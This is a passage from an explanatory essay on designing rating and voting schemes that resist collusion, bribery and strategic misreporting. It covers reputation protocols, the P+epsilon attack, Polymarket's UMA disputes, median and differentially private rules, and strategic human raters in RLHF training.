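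The raters' share of the work is much less practical. If half of the raters are reliable and the requester wants the better half of the items and accepts a loss of 0.2, the formulas give 10,000 ratings per rater and 150 for the requester, ignoring unknown constants. For the drawings, with a loss of 0.1, they give 12.5 million per rater and about 6,200 for the requester. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' number can probably come down a lot, while the requester's is already close to the minimum. If someone doubles the size of the crowd with fake accounts, $\alpha$ halves and the formula gives eight times as many ratings per rater.

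The standard for a reliable rater is fairly low. A rater who judges items as good or bad qualifies by agreeing with the requester 60% of the time, although the bound on the loss then rises from $\epsilon$ to $6\epsilon$. But reliable raters must make independent mistakes, which rules out people who copy the same language model. The method also doesn't give raters a reason to be reliable, so the requester still has to pay or persuade some of them to do the work.

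### Learning from one's own experience

People who use ratings sometimes find out for themselves whether the ratings were right, as when a diner tries a recommended restaurant. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) uses such experience in place of a requester's checks. Its protocol decides which users should deal with each other, or with items such as films and restaurants. It guarantees that honest users do nearly as well as if they had known all the manipulators from the start and avoided them.

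In his main example, random pairs of users get chances to do each other favours. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth slightly more on average to the recipient, but some favours turn out to be worthless. So if Bob says he got nothing from Alice, an outsider can't tell whether her favour was worthless, she never did it, or Bob is lying.

For each pair of users, the protocol stores the probability that they deal with each other, which starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm adjusts these probabilities slightly. It can "cut" links between groups whose dealings go badly and "join" users whose dealings go well. If a group of honest users were doing much worse than it would by dealing only with its own members, cutting its links to outsiders and joining its members would be a clear improvement, and the algorithm is guaranteed not to keep missing such improvements. This holds for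 every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

Over $k$ rounds per user, the average honest user loses at most a constant times $\rho k^{2/3}/\alpha$ compared with perfect exclusion, where $\rho$ is the largest possible payoff from one interaction and $\alpha$ is again the honest share. The gains from cooperation grow in proportion to $k$, so they eventually outweigh this loss. Suppose half of the users are honest and a favour is worth 2 three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the constant, honest users are guaranteed a net gain after about 4,100 rounds each, or 64 million if only a tenth of users are honest. No protocol can avoid such a loss entirely, because honest users need some bad experiences to identify the manipulators. Christiano proves that the loss must grow at least as fast as $k^{1/2}$.

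The protocol produces good decisions for its honest users but, unlike the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, doesn't produce a final list of the best items. Christiano also notes that honest users might gain by departing from the protocol, so it isn't incentive-compatible for them. The protocol assumes that the system can verify identities. It only accepts or rejects proposed interactions, so it won't help a buyer choose the best of a hundred sellers.

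### Malicious raters and no trusted answers

Without trusted answers, guarantees can be proved only when a much smaller share of raters is malicious. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies crowds in which some raters want money and others collude to cause damage regardless of pay. The malicious raters can distort the payments and so give the others a reason to lie.

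Their simplest rule pays each rater the estimated mutual information between her reports and those of a random peer. With many tasks, honesty is guaranteed to be best only to within a margin of about four times the share of malicious raters. In the plumber example, an honest client earns 0.18 when her peer is honest, so the guarantee becomes useless once more than about 4.5% of clients are malicious.

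A second rule removes this error by comparing each rater with each peer on a separate batch of tasks. A malicious peer can corrupt only his own batch, and a robust learning algorithm can recover the pattern in the honest peers' batches. The error disappears as the numbers of raters and tasks grow. But the proof allows at most one malicious rater in 900. This limit comes from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would raise it. The rule also assumes that the raters who want money use the same strategy on every task and base their reports only on the intended signal. It therefore doesn't protect against a shortcut they all share.

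### One honest observer

Schoenebeck and colleagues leave out people who are honest whatever the payments are. Milionis and colleagues argue that one such person can be enough in their networks of observers, much as one honest report was enough to discipline a person who controlled every other account. Their rule compares each observer with another chosen at random. They conclude that truthful reporting becomes the only equilibrium if there is any positive chance that some observer is unconditionally honest. Nobody has to know who that observer is, and the operator could also run an honest observer itself.

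Their proof compares what observers earn by lying together with what they would earn if everyone were truthful. But an observer deciding whether to leave a pact knows that the others will keep lying. A tiny chance of meeting someone honest is enough to make pact members report truthfully if they are otherwise indifferent between reports, but it may not be enough if leaving the pact would greatly reduce their pay. For example, a pact to swap two labels could survive, because an observer who told the truth would disagree with nearly everyone.

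Under other rules, the size of the chance matters. Suppose the plumber's clients are offered the original prizes of 1.54 and 2.62, and all the strategic clients always say "bad". A strategic client whose work was good gains by telling the truth only if she has at least a 72% chance of being compared with an honest client. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if the strategic raters all report the opposite of what they saw, one of them gains by switching to the truth only if more than half of the raters are honest.

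## Making collusive agreements hard to reach and keep

A coalition can fail even when it faces no honest outsiders. Its members have to find one another, agree on what to report, share the money and make sure nobody breaks the deal. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, illustrates the designer's options with an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker may bribe the supervisor to hide bad news. To prevent this, the employer must reward the supervisor for reporting the news. The reward must be at least the largest bribe the worker would pay, divided by a factor that rises with the cost of making a secret deal. If the worker would pay up to 10, but half of any bribe is lost to middlemen and the risk of getting caught, a reward of 5 is enough. The employer can therefore raise the reward, reduce what the worker gains by hiding the news, or make secret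 deals more expensive.

### When colluders keep secrets from each other

Colluders may lie to each other as well as to the requester. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, built this problem into a model of collusion, and Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, extended the model to people whose private information is correlated. Events happen in this order:

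1. Two people each learn something private, such as how much they would value a new bridge.
2. A planner announces how their reports will determine the size of the bridge and what each of them pays. Both can refuse to take part.
3. An outsider who wants to maximise the pair's total gain offers them a secret contract, which takes effect only if both accept.
4. Each tells the outsider what they know, truthfully or not, and the outsider tells them what to report.
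5. They report to the planner, and the outsider enforces any side payments.

Neither person can prove to the other what they know. If their information is independent, collusion doesn't make the planner worse off. The planner can shift payments between combinations of reports without changing what each person expects to pay, and this removes the pair's gain from lying together.

Correlation changes this. In a simplified example, the planner always builds the bridge, two neighbours each value it at 1 or 2, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other values it as they do. The planner charges each neighbour 4 if the other reports a value of 2, and pays each neighbour 1 if the other reports a value of 1. A neighbour who values the bridge at 2 expects to pay 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2, and one who values it at 1 expects to pay 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The planner collects the bridge's full value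 on average, and neither neighbour can lower their bill by lying. But if both agree to report 1, the planner pays them 1 each. If the chance were 51% instead of 60%, the charge would have to be 26.5 and the payment 23.5, which would make collusion even more tempting.

Laffont and Martimort show that a planner who expects collusion has to limit these swings. People who value the bridge highly then keep part of their gain, and the planner builds a smaller bridge than would be ideal. Both problems remain even when the correlation is close to zero. At exactly zero, the planner would face them even without collusion, so collusion does no further harm. When the correlation is almost perfect, honest reports rarely differ, so the planner can get close to the ideal result by refusing to build when they do.

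Peer prediction depends entirely on correlated information, so the reassuring result for independent information doesn't apply to it.

### Selling the job to the coalition

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found a more general way to make collusion harmless. In their main example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an ordinary auction that pays the lower bidder the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

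In Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must pay the other supplier its bid to do the job. A supplier with cost $\theta$ does best by bidding $1/2+\theta/3$ if the other uses the same formula. With costs of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the bids are about 0.57 and 0.67. The cheaper supplier does the job and earns 0.37, and the other keeps 0.10. The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers agree between themselves. Together they earn 2/3 minus the cost of the job, so they want the cheaper supplier to do it, as the buyer does.

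The method also works when the buyer's best plan is deliberately inefficient, as when an auctioneer refuses to sell below a minimum price. Colluders would like to undo the inefficiency, but they would need their members to reveal private information to do so. Members will reveal it only for a share of the gain, and after paying the buyer's fixed profit, the coalition has too little left to give them.

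With correlated information, the method fails for two suppliers but usually works for three or more. If only some suppliers collude, it still works for independent costs, provided the buyer can identify two coalition members and no supplier outside the coalition would regret being honest after learning everyone's costs. The method also requires suppliers who don't mind risk and can't collude over whether to take part. In the example, suppliers who talk beforehand could refuse the job whenever both their costs are above 2/3.

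Paid reporting fits these models poorly. Raters can often talk before they accept a job. More importantly, a supplier's cost affects what he wants, which gives him a reason to mislead his partners. A client's experience with Bob doesn't change which set of reports pays a full coalition the most, so clients can all say "bad" whatever happens without needing to learn anything from each other.

The requester also can't easily sell the job to the raters. In Che and Kim's model, the buyer knows how much the finished job is worth, but a review site doesn't know what a set of reviews is worth, because that depends on whether they are true. Paying the group a fixed total, as in the balanced payments of Miller and colleagues, removes the profit from lying, but the group can still avoid the work.

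Forecasters who disagree are a closer match. In the earlier example, three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90% and agree to report their average. Each receives what the forecast he or she told the group would have earned alone, plus a third of the extra money. If the 90% expert expects the others to be honest with the group, he or she can expect to earn 0.957 by telling them "90%" and 0.969 by telling them "100%", because more disagreement means more extra money to share. The group would then report 63% instead of 60%. But every member still receives at least what his or her stated forecast would have earned alone, so the experts' private information distorts the collusion but doesn't prevent it.

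### Keeping colluders apart

Random assignment makes colluders less likely to be compared with each other. When Alice and Carol know that the site will compare Alice's report with Carol's and Carol's with honest Dan's, they gain 0.47 in total by always saying "bad". If the site picks each client's reference at random from 100 clients, and the other 98 are honest, Alice and Carol each earn 0.68 by always saying "bad", compared with 1.41 for honesty. Side payments can't help because both of them lose. This protection assumes that colluders are a small share of the pool and can't choose their own jobs. It is weak if one person controls many accounts or if everyone follows the same advice on a public blog.

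A short response window is meant to stop raters from telling each other what they saw. The 30-second limit suggested in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* could work for labelling a photograph. A time limit is less useful for comparing two long documents, because a rater who has time to read them also has time to send a message. It also doesn't stop people from agreeing on a strategy the day before, and a person with two accounts can coordinate their reports without messaging anyone.

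Keeping reports secret makes deals harder to enforce. If Alice can't prove what she reported, her partners can't punish her for telling the truth, and Bob can't be sure that a bribe bought him anything. Secrecy would break the deal in which four clients report the opposite of the truth under Jurca and Faltings's prizes of 12.37 and 6.29, because the deal is profitable only if something binds the clients to it. It doesn't help against clients who always say "bad" under the original prizes of 1.54 and 2.62, because none of them wants to break the deal.

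Payments can also reveal reports. Under the original prizes, a client who shows her partners a payment of 2.62 proves that she said "bad". The site can make this harder by paying for many jobs in one sum. It would also have to avoid publishing reviews under clients' names.

A secret is worth more to sell the longer it stays useful. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, study committees whose members jointly hold the key to encrypted data. Enough members acting together can sell the key to someone who profits from reading the data early. If each round of data is worth 1 to the buyer and the same key works for 50 rounds, the penalty for selling it must be at least 50. If each round has its own key and a leak reveals nothing about later rounds, a penalty of 1 is enough. The model assumes that everyone finds out about the leak and that the sellers lose their place on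 the committee. Similar arithmetic should apply to a requester's list of test questions, which is worth much less to raters if the requester replaces it after each round.

### Rewarding the first colluder to defect

A requester can also pay colluders to betray each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contracts for a client who hires two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. The companies could avoid the work by agreeing on a wrong answer.

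Suppose the client pays each company 2 for a computation that costs the company 1. Each company also deposits 7. If their answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation for a fee of 5. A company with a wrong answer loses its deposit, which covers the fee and a bonus of 2 for an honest rival. Two honest companies earn 1 each, and two that submit the same wrong answer earn 2 each. But if one cheats and the other secretly does the work, the cheat loses 7 and the honest company earns 3. Each company therefore earns more by being honest, whatever the other does. In general, the deposit has to exceed the cost of the computation plus the fee.

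The companies can get around this with a side contract. The company that proposes the collusion offers its partner a bribe of 0.5, and each puts down a further deposit of 11 that it loses if it breaks the deal. Both now do best by submitting the wrong answer.

The client responds by offering immunity and a reward to the first company that reports the deal. The informer still submits the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its deposit under the side contract, but privately gives the client the right answer. The client then calls in the third party. The table shows what each company earns.

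| What the companies do | Proposer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Both cheat, with no side contract | 2 | 2 |
| The proposer cheats and the partner does the work, with no side contract | −7 | 3 |
| Both cheat under the side contract | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The partner breaks the side contract by submitting the right answer | 4 | −8 |
| The partner keeps to the side contract but informs the client | −7.5 | 3.5 |

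The partner earns the most by informing. A company that understands this won't propose the deal, so both do the work and the client never pays the reward. A company that reports a deal that never existed loses 5, because it has to put down the third party's fee when it informs. The client isn't out of pocket even if someone informs, because the two lost deposits cover the fee and most of the reward. In total, the client pays 2 for one correct answer.

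These contracts require a third party who can work out the one correct answer, which is much harder with human judgements. Suppose two raters judge which of two AI answers is better, each rater is right 85% of the time, and the third party is always right. Honest raters then disagree on about a quarter of the items. With the same payments as before, they earn an average of only 0.11 per item after lost deposits and fees.

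Betrayal also becomes less attractive. If the raters agree on an answer without reading anything, they still earn 2 each. A rater who secretly does the work earns about 1.2 on average, because her answer often matches the agreed one and is sometimes wrong when it differs. The two can therefore collude without a side contract. Raising the deposit above about 9.4 makes betrayal profitable again, but few raters would deposit more than four times their pay on each item. If one person controls both accounts, no deposit or reward will induce betrayal.

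### Bribes that cost nothing if they work

Dong and colleagues assume that no outsider pays the companies to cheat, and suggest larger deposits if someone might. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe that can succeed without costing the briber anything, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. The bribe targets a system that settles questions of fact by vote and pays $P$ to each voter in the majority. Without a bribe, voters who expect the others to be honest do best by being honest too.

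Suppose the true answer is "no". The briber promises a little more than $P$ to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins. A voter then faces these payments, where $\varepsilon$ is a small amount:

| | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "no" | $P$ | 0 |
| Vote "yes" | $P+\varepsilon$ | $P$ |

Voting "yes" now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes "yes", "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. He only has to convince voters that he can pay if the bribe fails, not that it will work. With 100 voters, $P=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most 49 people can vote "yes" and lose, so he never needs more than 53.90.

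Bob could do the same to the review site. He could promise 2.63 to any client who says "good" and is compared with someone who says "bad". A client who says "good" would then earn 1.54 if the other client says "good" and 2.63 if the other says "bad". Saying "bad" would earn nothing in the first case and 2.62 in the second, so "good" always pays more. If all the clients accept, nobody says "bad" and Bob gets perfect reviews without paying anything. Keeping the reports secret from Bob is a real defence, because he needs to know what each client reported.

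The voting system can't detect the attack from the votes alone. The Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) points out that an 80–20 vote looks the same whether the minority or the majority took bribes.

One defence Buterin considers is to let the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in this round, so that the briber also has to corrupt later rounds. But if the briber really pays for one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to cooperate with him. Another defence is for voters to split their votes so that the truth narrowly wins and a large minority collects the bribe. This fails because each voter still earns more by voting for the briber's side every time.

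A more practical defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, is to take deposits from voters and confiscate more from the losing side when the vote is close. If voters stand to lose a deposit of 20 as well as a reward of 1, the briber has to promise each of them more than 21. In the example with 100 voters, he would need over 1,000 instead of 53.90. He still pays nothing if the attack works, but fewer people can credibly promise that much.

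*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explores how a rival briber might also help. If someone else makes the same promise to people who vote "no" and lose, each voter earns slightly more by being in the minority. One of the bribers then has to pay unless the vote is unanimous.

Buterin notes that Bitcoin has a similar weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of success. But having many small participants may make bribery cheaper. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that each participant in a blockchain may have little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bear little of the damage. Suppose a false ruling would cost voters $1 million in total, and one voter would bear a thousandth of that. If her vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, voting for the false ruling would cost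 her only $10 on average.

### Disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events, uses a voting system of this kind to settle disputed results. Anyone can propose a result by putting down a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on the answer, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens. A July 2025 CoinDesk article, *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, says this encourages voters to follow the expected majority even when they think it is wrong.

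In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal. The market resolved to "yes" although no agreement had been reached. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large UMA holder cast enough votes to sway the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was unexpected and had come too soon, but it let the vote stand and refused refunds, saying this wasn't a market failure. It promised clearer rules.

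A larger dispute followed in July over whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. Particle News' *Polymarket Confirms No Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats* puts the total bet at over $237 million. The market was first marked "yes", matching many media descriptions of his outfit, but the final result on 8 July was "no". UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur defended the vote and said UMA would review its dispute rules.

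This case is less clear evidence of manipulation. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, and that people alleged manipulation after both the "yes" and the "no". Honest voters could have disagreed about what counts as a suit, or followed the earlier ruling because they expected others to.

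Voters can also talk to each other. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over results in an online chatroom. In December 2025, UMA holders had to vote on a question about Polymarket itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders had bet on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of the year, then disagreed over whether opening it to a small group of testers counted.

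The complaints in these cases were mostly about large token holders, not conditional bribes. A holder with enough tokens to swing a vote doesn't need to find partners, share the gains or worry about betrayal. If small holders expect the large holder to win, the penalty for voting with the minority gives them a reason to vote the same way without any agreement.

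## Raters who want to influence the result

Bob's friends want him to get good reviews whether or not he is a good plumber, and traders on Polymarket want disputed bets to go their way. These raters may care far more about the decision than about the fee for their judgement. If the requester can get trusted answers, it can filter out some of these raters' reports, as described earlier. Otherwise, it can pay more for accuracy, or choose a decision rule that gives them less to gain by lying.

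### When colluding experts will disclose everything

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studies experts who agree among themselves on what to disclose. Under fairly general conditions, a decision maker can get all the experts' information if and only if the resulting decision is Pareto undominated for them, meaning that no other available decision would be better for some of them and worse for none.

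Suppose a town wants to build a flood barrier of the right height, which only two engineers, Ann and Ben, know. Ann has ties to a builder and wants the barrier 1 metre higher than necessary, and Ben wants it 2 metres higher. If the right height is 3 metres, both would prefer 4, so they can both report whatever they would have reported if 4 were right. The town receives the same reports in both cases, so if it builds 4 metres when that is the right height, it will also build 4 metres when the right height is 3 and they collude in this way.

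Now suppose Ben owns land by the river and wants the barrier 1 metre lower than necessary. Any barrier above the right height is worse for Ben, and any below it is worse for Ann, so no lie benefits them both. The town could build whatever height they both name, and fine them equally if they name different heights. If each expects the other to be honest, neither gains by lying.

Ann or Ben might still push the other into a lie, since a large fine is worse than a slightly wrong barrier. In bargaining theory, their agreement depends on how much each would lose without one. Equal fines put them in equally strong positions, so they should settle on an even compromise between their wishes, which is the right height. If the town instead threatened to build nothing, Ben would mind less than Ann and could hold out for a lower barrier.

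Side payments make disclosure harder to achieve. If each metre matters twice as much to Ann as to Ben, she gains 2 and he loses 1 from a barrier 1 metre too high, so she can pay him to agree to it. When experts can pay each other, the honest decision is safe only if it gives them the highest total value.

When experts share a bias, stopping them from talking to each other may not help. Ali and Bohren consider a committee whose members agree with each other but not with the person who appointed them in *Should Straw Polls Be Banned?*. They show that she gains nothing by banning discussion before the vote if the committee plays the equilibrium it likes best and she must adopt a policy whenever enough members vote for it. She can sometimes gain from a ban if she can choose the equilibrium, or if her voting rule treats members differently.

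### How much an interest in the decision distorts forecasts

Experts who care about the decision have a reason to lie even when the requester can check their forecasts against outcomes. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) calculates how much damage this does. In its main example, a city asks $n$ experts for the probability of extreme weather and spends $\ell$ times the average answer on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company earns $C$ for every dollar the city spends.

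Suppose the city has a total budget of $\beta$ for the experts and pays each of them up to $\beta/n$ by the quadratic rule. An expert who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ expects to lose $(\beta/n)(p-q)^2$ in pay and gain $C\ell(p-q)/n$ from the extra spending. The most profitable exaggeration is

$$p-q=\frac{C\ell}{2\beta}.$$

If $\ell$ is \$100 million, the budget is \$1 million and the expert earns a tenth of a cent per dollar the city spends, the expert earns the most by overstating the probability by 5 percentage points. If all ten experts have the same interest, the city overspends by \$5 million. Doubling the budget halves the exaggeration, but no budget eliminates it.

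Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this is true of every payment rule, as long as the decision depends at all on the experts' beliefs. The unavoidable distortion is proportional to the experts' total outside interest divided by the budget, and it is larger when the decision responds more strongly to reports. In the flood example, adding experts also reduces the distortion if their total interest stays the same. But splitting a fixed budget among more experts gives each of them less reason to work. If the outside interest is a bribe, a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable.

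These results apply to experts who act separately. Colluders have more reason to exaggerate because each false report benefits all of them. If the ten experts choose their reports together and believe the probability is at most 50%, they make the most money when each overstates it by 50 points instead of 5. The city then overspends by \$50 million. The experts lose \$250,000 in pay but make \$500,000 from the extra spending.

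### Neighbours who ranked one another for grants

Small payments may be enough when each person has little influence on the decision. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked people in India to predict which local entrepreneurs would make the best use of extra capital. The sample was 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods around the city of Amravati, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. After collecting the rankings, the researchers gave US\$100 grants to a randomly chosen third of the entrepreneurs, which let them check how well the rankings predicted business growth.

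The neighbours knew a great deal about who would profit most from extra capital. The average return was 9.4% a month, but entrepreneurs whom their peers had ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, distributing the grants by ranking would have more than tripled the resulting growth. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

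Hussam and colleagues told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence who received a grant, which led people to lie in favour of friends and family. They partly corrected this by letting other participants hear each report and by making small payments for reports that matched the community's consensus.

Small payments can outweigh the temptation to lie about who should get a \$100 grant, because a lie benefits the rater only if it changes who gets the money, and even then the money goes to somebody else. Suppose a false ranking has a 5% chance of winning a friend \$100, and the rater values a dollar for the friend at half a dollar of her own. Lying is then worth \$2.50 to her, so a payment that makes honesty worth \$3 more than lying is enough.

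Neither measure would stop neighbours who agreed on a list beforehand. They would collect the payments because their reports would match the consensus, and if the reports were public, they could hear whether everyone kept to the deal. Secret reports make such deals harder to enforce but also make favouritism harder to notice. A requester should therefore consider whether collusion or favouritism is the bigger threat before making reports public.

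### Why a median resists groups

A requester that can't pay enough to make raters report truthfully can use a decision rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose five residents want flood barriers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 metres, and each prefers heights closer to her favourite. If the town builds the average of the reported heights, 3.4 metres, the resident who wants 6 metres can get it by claiming to want 19. If the town builds the median, the barrier is 3 metres high, and she can't raise it by exaggerating. A rule is strategyproof if no single person can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Hervé Moulin analysed rules of this kind in 1980 for people who each have one favourite point on a line.

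Groups cannot manipulate the median either. Suppose some residents want to raise the barrier above 3 metres. Anyone whose favourite is 3 or less would be worse off with a higher barrier, so only those who want more than 3 will join. They already report more than 3, and the other residents are a majority, so the group cannot raise the median by changing its reports. The same argument applies to groups that want a lower barrier, and it holds for coalitions of any size, including one that contains everybody.

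But the guarantee assumes that colluders don't pay each other. If each metre between the barrier's height and a resident's preferred height costs her 1, the residents who want 5 and 6 metres gain a total of 4 when the barrier rises from 3 metres to 5. The resident who wants 3 loses 2, so the other two can pay her 3 to say that she wants 5. The median also fails against false accounts (sybils). If the resident who wants 6 adds two of them, the median rises to 5.

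Groups can also gain without side payments when the decision has more than one part. Suppose a town takes the median separately for spending on the barrier and on roads, in millions:

| | Barrier she wants | Roads she wants | What matters more to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 4 | Barrier, twice as much |
| Beth | 4 | 0 | Roads, twice as much |
| Cath | 8 | 8 | Both equally |

If all three are honest, the town spends 4 on the roads and 4 on the barrier. Ann gets the roads she wants, but the town spends 4 more on the barrier than she wants, which she counts as a loss of 8. Beth also loses 8, because of the roads. If Ann and Beth both claim to want no spending on either, the town spends nothing, and each loses only 4 because she has given way on the issue that matters less to her.

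The deal depends on trust, because Ann would do even better by secretly telling the truth about roads. Under this rule, no resident can gain by lying on her own, as long as what she wants on one issue doesn't depend on what the town does about the other.

### Limiting everyone's influence

Another approach limits how much any report can change the result, whatever the reporter wants. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, adapted it from research on data privacy. A rule that chooses its result partly at random is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. These factors multiply when several reports change, so $t$ colluders can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon t}$.

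With $\varepsilon=0.01$, one person can change the probability of a result by about 1%. The table shows how much coalitions can change the probability of a result that would have a 20% chance if everyone were honest.

| Colluders | Largest factor | Highest probability | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $e^{0.1}=1.105$ | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| 50 | $e^{0.5}=1.649$ | 33.0% | 12.1% |

The same factor limits the coalition's total expected benefit, provided nobody's benefit can be negative. Ten colluders can therefore raise their total by at most 10.5%, and fifty by at most 65%. Avigad's 2008 lecture on McSherry and Talwar's work, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, notes that this limit holds even if colluders pay one another. It also applies to one person with 50 accounts. Ordinary strategyproof rules, by contrast, generally offer no guarantee against collusion (Pai and Roth,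 2013, *Privacy and Mechanism Design*).

One way to build such a rule is the exponential mechanism, which makes options with higher scores exponentially more likely to win. In a vote, it can choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon v/2}$, where $v$ is the number of votes that option received. If 600 of 1,000 raters prefer option A and 400 prefer option B, A wins 73% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If 50 of A's supporters switch to B, A still wins 62% of the time.

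A majority vote would have done better here, because A would have been certain to win in both cases. The randomness helps when the vote is close. If A leads by 510 to 490, 11 people switching sides would turn a certain win into a certain loss under majority rule, but under the exponential mechanism they would only reduce A's chance of winning from 52.5% to 49.8%.

This protection makes the result less reliable in small groups. For the more popular option to win 99% of the time, it needs a lead of about 919 votes. That lead requires 96% support among 1,000 raters but only about 50.5% among 100,000. Each person's possible influence also adds up over repeated decisions. Across 50 separate decisions with $\varepsilon=0.01$, one person can influence the combined results as much as 50 colluders can influence one decision. A requester whose raters each label many items therefore has to limit each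 person's total influence, not just the influence of each label.

Pai and Roth also describe a drawback of this approach, which is that when no report makes much difference, any report serves the rater nearly as well as the truth. Raters then have little reason to lie, but also little reason to read the items carefully. Huang and Kannan's *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* adds payments that make honesty exactly optimal while the choice itself remains differentially private. This stronger guarantee covers participants acting alone, not groups.

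### Raters who want to change an AI model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use preference data to estimate a reward function that scores answers, then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this training acts as an implicit voting rule. It often resembles the Borda count, in which an option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. Raters who want the model to share their views may therefore vote strategically.

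Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. We can describe it with one rater who cares only about humour and another who cares only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, a model that maximises their total satisfaction gives answer A, which is worth 0.5 to each.

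But the first rater can pretend to dislike detail as much as she likes humour. Answer A then appears to be worth 0 to her and 0.5 to the other rater, while B appears to be worth 0.75 to her and 0 to the other. The model switches to B, which raises the first rater's satisfaction to 0.75 and lowers the second's to 0.

The damage can be much greater than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The lie makes the model choose an answer that is slightly better for that rater and worthless to everyone else.

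### What it costs to remove the incentive

Preventing such lies completely can be just as damaging. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof training rule for $k$ raters achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the greatest possible total satisfaction. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random rules, which show that with three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one particular voter, always choose between the same two options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

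Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, which is worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, which is worth nearly 1 to each of them. A rule that picks one rater's favourite gives a total satisfaction of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 10. A rule that resists manipulation by groups must also resist manipulation by single raters, so the same limit applies to it.

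Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that the model can adjust each relevant feature of its answers independently. Their rule estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. Because the estimates contain errors, a single rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on this gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

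Assuming that the features are independent is a strong assumption. For example, a model can't always give more detail without making its answers longer. The method also assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.

The guarantee doesn't extend to groups of raters who collude. Suppose three raters judge a model on humour, formality and detail, each of which can range from −1 to 1. Each rater's true weights are 3 for a different feature and −1 for the other two. If they report honestly, the median weight for every feature is −1, so the model minimises all three and each rater's satisfaction is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. If they all pretend to like every feature, the model maximises all three and each rater's satisfaction rises to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

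Zapechelnyuk's condition implies that honest disclosure can't be sustained here if all three raters collude, because they can all do better than the honest result. Two raters can do even better by colluding against the third. If each claims to like the other's favourite feature and dislike the third rater's, they get 3 each and the third gets −5.

This example also shows a problem with the claim that the rule approaches the best possible result as the developer adds raters and comparisons. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight. That is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically, but here the average is +1/3 and the median is −1. Adding raters of the same three types in equal numbers doesn't close the gap.

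### Charging groups for their influence

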